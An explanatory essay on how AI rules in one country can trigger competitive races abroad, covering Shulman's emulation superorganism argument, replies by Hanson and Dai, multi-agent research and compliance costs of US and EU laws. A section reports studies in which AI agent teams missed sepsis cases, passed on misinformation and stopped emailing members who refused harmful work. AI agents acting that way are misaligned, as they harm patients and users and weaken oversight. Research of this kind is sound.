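# AI regulation across countries and the race it can create

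## The argument and the ideas behind it

Each government's rules for artificial intelligence (AI) apply only within its jurisdiction, the territory where it has the power to make and enforce law. This may be a country, a US state or the European Union. But companies and armies that use AI compete across these borders, so a rule that a government adopts for good reasons at home can also strengthen or weaken its position abroad.

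Suppose two rival countries, A and B, have economies and armies of equal size. Engineers then invent a form of AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply than people. The government of A considers it dangerous or cruel and bans it, while the government of B allows it. B's economy grows faster, and B can eventually afford more research and weapons than A. A's government must then either give up the ban to keep up with B or risk B becoming strong enough to decide how people live in both countries.

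Carl Shulman described this problem in a short passage of *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a paper about digital minds. Parts of his reasoning depend on peculiarities of the specific form of AI he had in mind.

### Emulations and superorganisms

A whole brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to do that person's mental work. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning the structure of one brain, building the model from the scan and running it on suitable hardware, where it would behave in essentially the same way as the original. The paper distinguishes emulation from simulation, which reproduces outward results without the internal causes. It hypothesizes that engineers would need a complete record of the brain's parts and of the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment,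 but would not need to understand how the brain produces thought.

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The Allen Institute, a medical research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that researchers had basic models of nearly all the neurons in a worm and in the fruit fly, which has 140,000. Scientists expected to emulate a full fruit fly brain in three to eight years. They thought emulating a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, was probably a few decades away.

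For an economist, the important thing about an emulation is that it is a file its owner can copy, speed up, store and delete. Shulman reasons that owners would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than the rent on its computer. The extra workers would push wages down, and the extra demand for computers would push rents up, until an emulation's wage just covered its hardware. By then, most human wages would have fallen below what a human needs to live.

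In a market that tight, even a modest advantage decides which emulations can keep paying for hardware. Shulman thought superorganisms would have that advantage. A superorganism is a group of digital minds, usually copies of one another, whose members share aims and accept deletion or replacement for the sake of the group. He expected such a group to produce more than emulations that care about their own survival, mainly because it can copy and delete its members freely as the work requires. It could then outbid those emulations for computers, and they would no longer be able to afford hardware. This can happen without anyone planning it, which is why the paper's title refers to evolution.

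Shulman argues that a copy of a human being could consent to deletion, because some people already hold views that would allow it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity. For someone who agrees, being deleted and replaced with last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Other people might dread deletion but accept it for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. People who would accept deletion need not be common, since owners can choose whom to copy.

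Even a selfish emulation has some reason to move in this direction. If it makes two copies of itself and cares equally about both, it has a motive to train them to care about each other, because it will then get more of what it wants.

### From a national ban to a world order

So far this describes an unregulated market. A government could step in and forbid superorganisms, and Shulman considers that possibility briefly. His reasoning comes to five claims:

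1. A national ban on superorganisms is costly to the country that adopts it.
2. The cost shifts the international balance of economic and military power towards countries without a ban.
3. Other governments then drop their own bans, or the unrestricted country spreads its values as it grows stronger, by force if need be.
4. Enforcing a ban is hard throughout, even at home.
5. Only some form of global governance would stop the process.

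Shulman hedges most of this with "might" and "could", but he concludes more firmly that competition within and between jurisdictions "would thus tend" to leave superorganisms in the majority. The passage on regulation takes up less than one of the paper's seven pages of text. It contains no formal model of its own and no historical evidence about how governments behave, and Shulman calls the whole "a very brief sketch". It is best read as a set of hypotheses, each with assumptions that could turn out false.

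A country that forbids superorganisms but still allows emulations loses only the difference in output between the two. Shulman assumes that this difference is large. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in his 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. In his view, contracts and property rights would secure most of the same gains, because an emulation can agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. Shared values also have drawbacks. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge back into one mind, and a single version that is average at everything may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson concluded that emulation groups might be somewhat larger than present organisations, but saw no reason to expect them to span a civilisation. If he is right, a country that bans superorganisms loses little output, and the later steps of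 the argument have little force.

The shift in power depends on how fast economies grow. Shulman had in mind economies that double every few weeks, a figure he took from Hanson's work on growth. At familiar growth rates the pressure is far weaker. A country growing at 5 per cent a year needs about 36 years to become twice the size of an initially equal rival growing at 3 per cent. Shulman also has to assume that the unrestricted country keeps its advantage long enough to matter, and that its government can turn wealth into military strength before others respond.

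In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules in turn so as not to lose ground to governments with weaker ones. Usually this involves companies or investors that can move to wherever the rules suit them. Shulman's version works even if no one moves, because B can outgrow A from within its own borders, and A's government reacts to that growth. He assumes that A's government would see the gap in time and would care more about closing it than about whatever the ban was protecting.

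On his account, a government that refuses to react is not protected, because the stronger country's values may spread anyway. This makes the third claim harder to refute than it looks, since a critic has to rule out both routes. But B's government may not want to impose anything on A, or A may persuade B to adopt the ban. A might also have weapons that deter an attack.

Shulman replies to the last of these. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would still kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would regard that as a disaster. For a superorganism, it would be little different from the deletion and replacement its members go through every day, because it could rebuild its numbers on new hardware, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it. The example works only if saved copies and the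 means of building new computers survive the retaliation.

Shulman says little about enforcement beyond a parenthetical remark that a government might need emulations, and perhaps superorganisms, as police officers because their values would stay stable. The state would then be running what it forbids everyone else to run. Shulman does not explain why human police would fail, though emulations would presumably be hard for people to track because they run faster than people and exist as files.

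His final claim uses the term "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic or dictatorial world government, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another. Any of these could solve coordination problems that a world of independent states cannot, such as competition over AI rules.

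Shulman may have asked for more than the problem requires. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, lists three things that could in principle halt competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. If defence is cheap enough, A can stay poorer than B and still keep its own laws. A treaty that covered one technology and left taxes and borders to its members might be enough to protect a ban, though it too would fall short of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Shulman discusses treaties between rival states, with joint teams of inspectors, but treats them as a step towards a singleton.

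The remedy also has dangers. Bostrom points out that a state with a ruinous economic system may today fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or follow a neighbour's example and reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Competition between countries weakens foolish bans as well as wise ones, and Shulman's argument alone offers no way to tell them apart.

### From emulations to AI in general

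If the problem could arise only from emulated brains, it would be decades away. But Wei Dai (2019) reached a similar conclusion without relying on them in the blog post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human mental work.

Dai began by asking why companies stop growing. In many industries, larger firms have an advantage because they can spread their fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or mislead each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Much of the cost arises because people want different things. Managers have to monitor staff, staff conceal what they know, and departments pursue their own interests. If every worker were a copy of one AGI, and each copy tried to do what the chief executive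 wants, nearly all of these costs would disappear and the company could grow much larger. Purely in terms of output, Dai saw no reason why copies of a single AGI could not run an entire economy.

Dai thought it plausible that some governments would see this too, nationalise their productive resources and place them under one AGI, perhaps one controlled by a supreme leader or a small group. They could then out-compete countries unwilling to do the same, unless those countries had some offsetting advantage.

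Dai expected AI groups to grow larger than groups of emulations. An emulation manager who gives each task to the person whose emulation does it best ends up with workers who have different values and must bargain with one another. If she uses copies of one person instead, she gives up specialised talent. Copies of an AGI could probably each specialise and still keep the same aims. He allowed that the more advanced techniques for keeping emulations in line might close much of the gap.

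In Shulman's case the restriction is a government ban on an exotic kind of workforce, but in Dai's the country that holds back may simply have kept its competition law, private ownership and limits on state power, none of which were created with AI in mind. Dai's argument is open to some of the same doubts. As Hanson observed of emulations, minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. An economy run by copies of one system could also fail everywhere at once if that system had a flaw. And if several countries have equally capable AI and all reorganise in this way, none of them pulls ahead.

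Shulman himself later made the argument about AI in general, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2024) published as *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He imagines that the United States forgoes enormous incomes by refusing to permit new construction, while the United Arab Emirates becomes a "regulatory haven", allows the building and multiplies its income a hundredfold. He expects this success to push stricter countries to change their rules, and thinks the haven might also gain military dominance. The rules at stake in this version are ordinary limits on building, and it doesn't involve superorganisms.

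### Three kinds of rule

Companies now apply similar reasoning to much lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a warning from OpenAI about regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity or a company to the place whose rules suit it best. OpenAI argued that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security" by slowing progress. Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition in AI. Whether Shulman's reasoning supports such statements depends on the kind of rule.

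A duty to test or disclose requires a developer to check a model for dangers, or to give a regulator or the public information about it. The developer pays for the staff and computing time and can then sell the product. This expense does not necessarily rise with the value of what the model does, so it may become smaller relative to that value as AI becomes more productive.

How much a country loses by delaying a release depends on how fast everyone else is moving. Suppose that a rule keeps a country six months behind a rival on the same path of growth. If the rival's economy doubles every 25 years, the country's economy will be a little over 1 per cent smaller than the rival's. If the rival's doubles every month, the country's will be one sixty-fourth the size. The benefits of a delay also depend on when it happens. In the second part of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice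 organisation, Shulman argued that a pause would do far more good once AI is automating its own improvement than it would earlier, and that an early voluntary pause might even use up the chance of a later one. He saw a stronger case for binding international controls nearer the point when that automation begins.

A country that bans a use of AI gives up the whole benefit of that use for as long as the ban lasts. If the use would have raised the growth rate, the loss compounds every year. Shulman's 2010 argument is about this kind of ban.

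In practice, a duty to test becomes a delay if the developer must wait for a regulator to approve the results, and it becomes a ban if no model can pass. But even if a ban on superorganisms might set off Shulman's chain of events, it doesn't follow that a disclosure duty requiring some paperwork would. Anyone who uses his reasoning against such a duty has to show separately that it slows growth enough to change the balance between countries.

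## What a country gives up by banning AI superorganisms

Shulman gives four reasons to expect superorganisms to produce far more than the workers, human or digital, who would replace them under a ban. Most depend on the superorganisms' members accepting deletion. Some of the advantages would raise output only once, while others would keep raising it.

### Shulman's four advantages

People do their best work for only part of the day because they tire, get bored, lose concentration and sleep. The owner of an emulation could save its state at regular intervals, find out when it worked best, and start a copy from that state whenever a short job came in. After the job, the owner would delete the copy and run another fresh one on the same computer. For a longer job, the owner would first let a copy learn what the job required, then save it again and use copies of that version for short pieces of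 the work. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

He compares the gain to a flat multiplier that applies once, since a worker who is always at their peak cannot get fresher. A threefold gain is worth about 1.6 doublings of an economy. A country without this gain would be about 40 years behind a rival whose economy doubles every 25 years, but only about seven weeks behind one whose economy doubles every month. The gap would widen if emulations also built the computers they run on, because the rival would have more output to turn into new computers.

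Training experiments could keep producing gains. An owner could put thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different courses, test them all, and use the best as the starting point for the next round. The owner could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, so the method works only if the owner can delete the failures and reuse their computers. Because each round builds on the last, a country that forbids the experiments falls further behind every time.

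How far a country with a ban falls behind depends on whether it can use the methods developed elsewhere. Some methods would work only on the emulation the owner developed them on, while others would also work on unrelated emulations. The country could adopt these without running the experiments itself, much as a country can use a medicine that it would not have allowed anyone to test. Shulman notes that superorganisms gain more when their methods transfer less.

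Deletion would also help keep workers loyal. An owner could test a saved emulation in staged situations and inspect its software until its loyalties were clear. Copies of it would start with the same loyalties but change with experience, so the owner would delete each one before it changed much and replace it with a fresh copy. The copies would need less supervision and could work together even where no court can enforce an agreement.

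The last advantage, which comes from shared values rather than deletion, is that improvements to emulations would be easier to profit from. A company that has spent heavily on a better emulation must earn the money back, but if the emulation copies itself freely, the wage for its skills soon falls to the cost of hardware. Patents and copyright might help, but Shulman expects enormous pressure to evade them, because emulation labour would be a far larger part of business costs than any program is today. Members of a superorganism would refrain from making too many copies, and the profits could pay for more experiments. But there are other ways to fund improvements. AI companies now keep their most valuable models on their own servers and sell access to them, which protects their income whatever the models' values are. A government could also pay for the research out of taxes.

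### Hanson's alternative

Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain and don't guarantee good coordination. Values are more unified within one brain than within a family or species, and within a team or firm than within a nation. He took this as a sign that agreement on values is hard to achieve on a large scale.

As Hanson read it, Shulman's case assumes that a mind's values are like a small file that an owner can install in every part of a large system with almost no effort. Hanson doubted that values separate so easily from the rest of a mind. Parts of a system that adapt to different conditions may come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences may take a lot of work. An owner who avoids this by constantly resetting the parts to one template loses specialised skills, and much innovation with them. Hanson also thought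 that making minds more loyal would probably damage something else, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have long shaped human minds for loyal teamwork.

He relied on property rights, trade and contracts rather than shared values, with emulations agreeing to a short life before they are created. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and more efficient farmers have often out-competed them, all without shared devotion. Owners would still favour emulations that accept their contracts peacefully, but peaceful acceptance requires much less than devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of one person from robbing or enslaving copies of another. Applying the same rights among copies of a single person would add little expense.

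Hanson granted in an addendum that copies of the same intensely trained emulation would probably do all the work in some range of tasks, and that they would coordinate a bit better because they have similar values. He saw no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

Contracts could replace some of the advantages Shulman describes better than others. Copying workers at their peak and experimenting on them require only a worker who has agreed in advance to deletion. Controlling copying is harder, because people who pirate a worker haven't signed a contract. Hanson also doesn't discuss whether these contracts would be legal. A government that bans superorganisms because it objects to mass deletion would be unlikely to allow the same deletions under contract. With his alternative, a country would give up little by banning superorganisms only if the law forbade devotion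 to the group but still permitted workers with short lives.

### Do shared aims let a company grow without limit?

Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of one AI would keep the savings from size that human companies lose to conflicts of interest. This requires only that the copies share their aims, so it doesn't depend on deletion.

One of the savings he has in mind comes from mergers between monopolies. Suppose the only maker of car engines builds one for £1,000 and sells it to the only carmaker for £1,500. The carmaker passes the markup on to its customers, so some people don't buy a car even though they would have paid more than it really cost to make. If the two companies merge, the engine division can charge the car division £1,000, and those people buy cars. Human companies can merge too, but the merged company has more people whose goals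 conflict.

Dai also points out that people with different aims often can't get the truth from each other by asking. If a monopolist asks a customer the most she would pay, she has good reason to name a low figure. Copies of one AI have the same aims, so each could tell the others whatever they needed to know.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling, but he raised another problem in the comments under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. In his experience of large companies, he had wanted what the company wanted, but its plan was too big and complicated for him to understand. Explaining such a plan to every worker could be very expensive, even if all of them were perfectly loyal.

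Dai answered that nobody would have to explain it. In the "divisions" model, which he took from Hanson, a huge company could run each division like a separate business, under a chief executive who steps in only when coordination between divisions would bring a clear gain. Shah replied that the company would then lose the information that competition provides, because its divisions would survive or fail together. Dai said that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it lost money. Shah noted that this works less well if each division is the only supplier in its field, with nothing to compare it with. But Shah guessed that this effect was small, and came to agree that conflicts of interest hurt companies more than poor communication does.

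Dai remained somewhat doubtful because Hanson had remarked that minds with perfectly matched values may still coordinate badly. He had asked Hanson what else coordination requires but received no answer.

The divisions model protects Dai's claim, but it also implies that a ban gives up less. If the parts of a giant company mostly behave like separate businesses, a country that keeps them separate loses only what the chief executive's occasional interventions would have added. In the car example, this is £500 off the price of an engine. Such losses could be large across an economy, but Dai gives no estimate.

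### What teams of AI agents have achieved

Nobody can test these claims on emulations. The closest substitute is a team of AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Most teams are copies of one model with different instructions, and their operators start and delete copies at will.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents took about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's staff did part of the organising. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems, and used a coding tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on.

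It is unclear how much the size of the group mattered. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who gave less than 10 per cent of the credit to the use of many agents and most of it to the strength of the model. Brown had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came with the increase from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were well ahead after two hours, but groups of ten or thirty caught up with more time.

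Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, built something closer to a superorganism. They trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every member was a copy of the same model, and the training rewarded each one for the joint result. Working as a company raised the model's score on a test of mathematical proofs from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent. The average gain over 16 tests was 3.6 percentage points, and coding did not improve. A single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole company recovered about four fifths of the gain but took about three times as long, so the company's main advantage was speed.

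How much a team of AI agents helps depends on the kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 arrangements with equal computing budgets. The best team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. The worst team did 70 per cent worse on a planning task in which each step depends on the one before. Using a team also tended to lower performance where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. This limit isn't fixed. In Anthropic results collected by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent on a test of web research when working alone and 93.3 per cent when working as a team, though the results don't show whether the team used more computing power.

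### Where copies get in each other's way

Two papers show the drawbacks that Shah described. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams built from one model improved up to a certain size and then got worse, while the amount of text they processed grew with the square of the number of agents. On the customer-service tasks in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), teams of smaller models scored 30.5 percentage points below a single agent on the same budget. About three quarters of that gap came from attempts that ran out of budget.

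An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that coordination requires more than shared values. Nine identical agents each had to send a job to service A or service B without seeing what the others chose. Together the services could complete eight jobs, but only if the agents split up. In some trials all nine read the same evidence, drew the same conclusion and chose A, which left B idle. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 81 per cent, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. People make different choices partly because they differ from one another. Identical agents need a way to communicate or a rule that tells them apart, and either is easy to provide.

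Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, measured what similarity costs on tasks where only the best attempt counts. They compared three uses of 100 agents: 100 working alone, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. Ten teams of ten beat the single large team by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where they tried one. They also beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. If one attempt scores μ on average with a standard deviation of σ, the best of *N* independent attempts scores about

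μ + σ√(2 ln *N*).

Cooperation raises the average score, μ. On one task, a team of ten averaged 79.0 points, while the expected best score among ten agents working alone was 69.1. But a single large team makes only one attempt, so *N* is 1 and the second term is zero. The team's average also doesn't keep rising with size. It fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 agents.

This finding supports Shah's worry about lost competition, but it is weaker evidence against a superorganism than it looks. It counts against putting everyone on one team, whoever owns that team. A single owner could still run ten separate teams and keep the best result, which is close to what Dai proposed and to what OpenAI did.

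Economists describe the returns to adding workers with an exponent, λ, where *n* people working in parallel finish a task about *n*^λ times as fast as one. Understanding AI reports an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams made up of copies of one OpenAI model. A hundred agents would then be 10 to 25 times as fast as one. Ord notes that economists find similar values for human teams. This bears directly on Dai's claim, because if conflicting aims were the main reason human teams gain less from each added worker as they grow, copies of one model should have a clearly higher λ. Dai could fairly reply that λ mostly reflects duplicated work, and that office politics slows human companies further.

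*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) also offers some evidence on groups whose aims do differ. In one test, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. One copy of Claude Opus 5 serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents for each researcher achieved 30 per cent, even though they could message each other. Without a leader, then, the comparison appears to favour Dai strongly. In groups of four and eight, adding a leader with orders to put the most valuable jobs first raised the separate agents' result above the single agent's, and each agent still served its own researcher. In a simulated clinic, better standing instructions raised the success rate of separate agents from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for one agent serving all the patients. Rules and a leader made up for the lack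 of shared aims, as Hanson would expect. However, these agents had little reason to cheat, unlike many real competitors.

### Copies that behave differently in a group

In the argument about loyalty, Shulman assumes that an owner who has tested one copy knows how a thousand will behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this assumption. The agents in each team were copies of the same model, but each had its own role and its own record of the work, and none could see another's reasoning. A project manager divided each programming task into eight parts and gave them to eight programmers, who could not message one another. The researchers repeated this with five Anthropic models, about 30 times for each arrangement, and compared the results with those of a single agent.

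In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a perfect program would have had to spend an average of $1,445 per patient to catch that many cases. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss.

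Teams of agents caught a smaller share of patients' cases than a single agent did, but the size of the gap depended on the model. It was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a news recommender task, teams let through more misinformation than a single agent, by 3 to 17 points. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, so the gap did not consistently grow or shrink with capability.

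Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers kept to their own parts of the program. Often none of them ran the finished program on real patient records, and those who noticed it missing cases were less likely to fix it than a lone agent. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task. They accounted for 16 per cent on the recommender, which was not statistically significant, so something else must have contributed to the gap there.

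Teams did best when one programmer was in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's code.

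The teams had not become less productive, since their programs saved money by treating fewer people. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of similar tasks, found that teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. When some members refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. An owner who had tested each copy alone would have missed this. So Hanson was right that minds with the same values can fail as a group, but he expected the remedy to take a lot of resources, and here it took one job description and a document.

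### What the size of the loss depends on

How much a country gives up probably depends most on the wording of the ban. If the ban covers only groups devoted to a common cause, companies can still use contracts, hired leaders and separately owned copies, and the country may lose little. If it also covers short-lived copies and experiments that end in deletion, it rules out Hanson's alternative as well as the superorganism. A ban that broad would forbid most commercial use of present AI, because companies routinely start copies of a model for one task and discard them afterwards.

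The loss also depends on how much speed matters. If a single agent can do most of a team's work but takes three times as long, the delay matters little in a slowly growing economy. In the economy Shulman describes, which doubles every few weeks, a project that took three months instead of one would finish after the economy had doubled more than once in the extra two months. A ban would slow work that divides easily, such as searching for a proof or analysing many companies, more than work whose steps must be done in order.

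Teams may also get better at cooperating. Zarov and colleagues' training raised their company's average score from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent on tests it had not trained on, and developers have only recently begun to train models in groups. If λ rose from 0.6 to 0.9, a hundred copies would be 63 times as fast as one, rather than 16 times, and a country that banned large teams would lose about four times as much speed. It could recover some of that speed by copying training methods from abroad, provided they work on its own models and its law allows them.

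## What today's AI rules cost

A ban on teams of AI agents would be unusual, because much of current AI law lets companies keep their products but requires them to test, document or report something.

Suppose a law requires a developer to test every new model for dangerous abilities before selling it. The tests cost money, which usually comes out of profit. This expense slows development only if the developer would otherwise have spent the money on research or computers. Staff time is harder to replace, because the engineers who know a model well enough to test it are often the ones who would otherwise be building the next one. If the developer must wait for a regulator's approval, it loses sales in the meantime, but its own researchers can keep using the model.

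The developer may also decide that releasing a product in a country isn't worth the trouble. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the European Union, citing regulatory uncertainty. Europeans went without the model, but Meta could keep developing it. Investment that moves abroad probably does a country more lasting harm, because the companies it would have funded never start there. AI may develop just as fast worldwide, but a rival country may gain the investment and the companies.

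### The price of a test

Late in 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the safety rules then under debate in the United States would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model. These included New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Most of SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). As Alexander describes them, these laws require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and to check whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. If a model could, its developer must tell the government.

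Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. Large companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million. He guessed that OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would be at most 0.1 per cent of the total. People at AI companies told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent overall. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for the demands he expected next, such as outside audits. On these figures, a country able to train a model ten times as big as its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times as big.

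Testing's share of the total depends heavily on the guess about training costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for the leading models of 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Tests costing $25 million would be 5 per cent of a $500 million programme, fifty times Alexander's share. But a company can use the same testers, like the same computers, for many models. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build, and a year of tests would cost less than 1 per cent of that. Alexander's final figure depends more on the judgment of the people he asked than on this arithmetic.

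Even a thorough outside check can take little staff time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a little more than half a year of one person's work, plus about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff.

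Publishing the results could have hurt Anthropic more. The company had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, said that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research might give others a road map. A law requiring developers to publish such details could reduce their lead even if complying took little time. Requiring developers to report the details confidentially to a regulator instead would avoid most of that loss.

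### A tax or a speed limit

Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argued that no company can keep safety work separate from everything else it does. Facebook's legal department has around 2,000 people, 2.5 per cent of its staff, but Krishnan thinks the strain on the business is far greater than that. He granted that Facebook presumably considers this worthwhile. He also wondered whether the most talented young researchers would want to join a company with more compliance work.

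Alexander answered in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that he had already raised his figure from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent to account for this friction, and that raising it again would count the friction twice. Krishnan replied that he saw friction as a limit on how fast a company can move, while Alexander was treating it as a tax.

A rule that leaves a developer with less computing power delays it by a fixed amount, while a rule that slows its work delays it more each year. Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as worth one to two years. On that scale, a developer with 2 per cent less computing power stays three to six days behind where it would otherwise have been. A developer that works 2 per cent more slowly is about seven days behind after one year and five weeks behind after five.

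Krishnan doesn't measure the slowdown, and nobody knows how fast Facebook would move with fewer lawyers. Another commenter pointed out that the leading companies already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. Much of the work is applied research on testing models, which the commenter thought people were generally happy to do. For these companies, the law mainly adds paperwork and legal risk.

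The cost would rise if politicians later made the rules stricter, as Krishnan says they did in finance after 2008. California considered a stricter law, SB 1047, but its governor vetoed it in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares that bill with SB 53. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits, and before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely. Fines for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million if that cost was $1 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

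### Forecasts for Europe and California

The best-known estimate for the EU's AI Act is that it adds 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, produced this figure with two consultancies in a study for the European Commission in late 2020. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS researchers complained that critics had misused it. The 17 per cent applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that assesses students, and only to companies that don't yet meet any of the requirements. The researchers assumed that a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, so the extra cost would be at most 1.7 per cent of all AI spending.

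Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, quoted by Portfolio Adviser, put the total cost at €31 billion by 2025. The think tank, which is critical of the Act, had apparently applied the 17 per cent to all AI systems. Applying it only to high-risk systems, assumed to be a tenth of the total, reduces the estimate to about €3 billion.

Mueller also estimated that a company with a turnover of €10 million would lose 40 per cent of its profit if it deployed a high-risk system. The figure makes sense if the company makes a profit of €1 million a year and pays about €400,000 to comply. But most of that would be the one-off cost of setting up a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. CEPS put this cost at €193,000 to €330,000, with €71,400 a year for maintenance. After the first year, the loss would be about 7 per cent of profit. According to ITIF's *The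 Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left out the cost of these systems because they believed most companies making AI already had them.

Neither side knew how many systems would count as high-risk. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out that, according to the study itself, the true share was unknown and companies would change their investments in response to the law. If companies avoid high-risk uses, they will spend little on compliance, but customers will lose products, and no estimate of compliance costs includes that loss. According to the study, the upfront cost might also keep small companies out of the market. The Commission has since proposed simpler documentation for smaller companies, which it expects to save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025).

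California's privacy agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, which halved their expected cost. The agency's estimate of the ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The lower figure is about $480 million a year, in an economy that produces roughly $4 trillion a year.

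Official estimates of compliance costs may be too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their answers implied much higher costs than the official estimates. This is weak evidence because the chatbots had no records of what companies actually spent, though the official figures are also forecasts.

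### What happened after the GDPR

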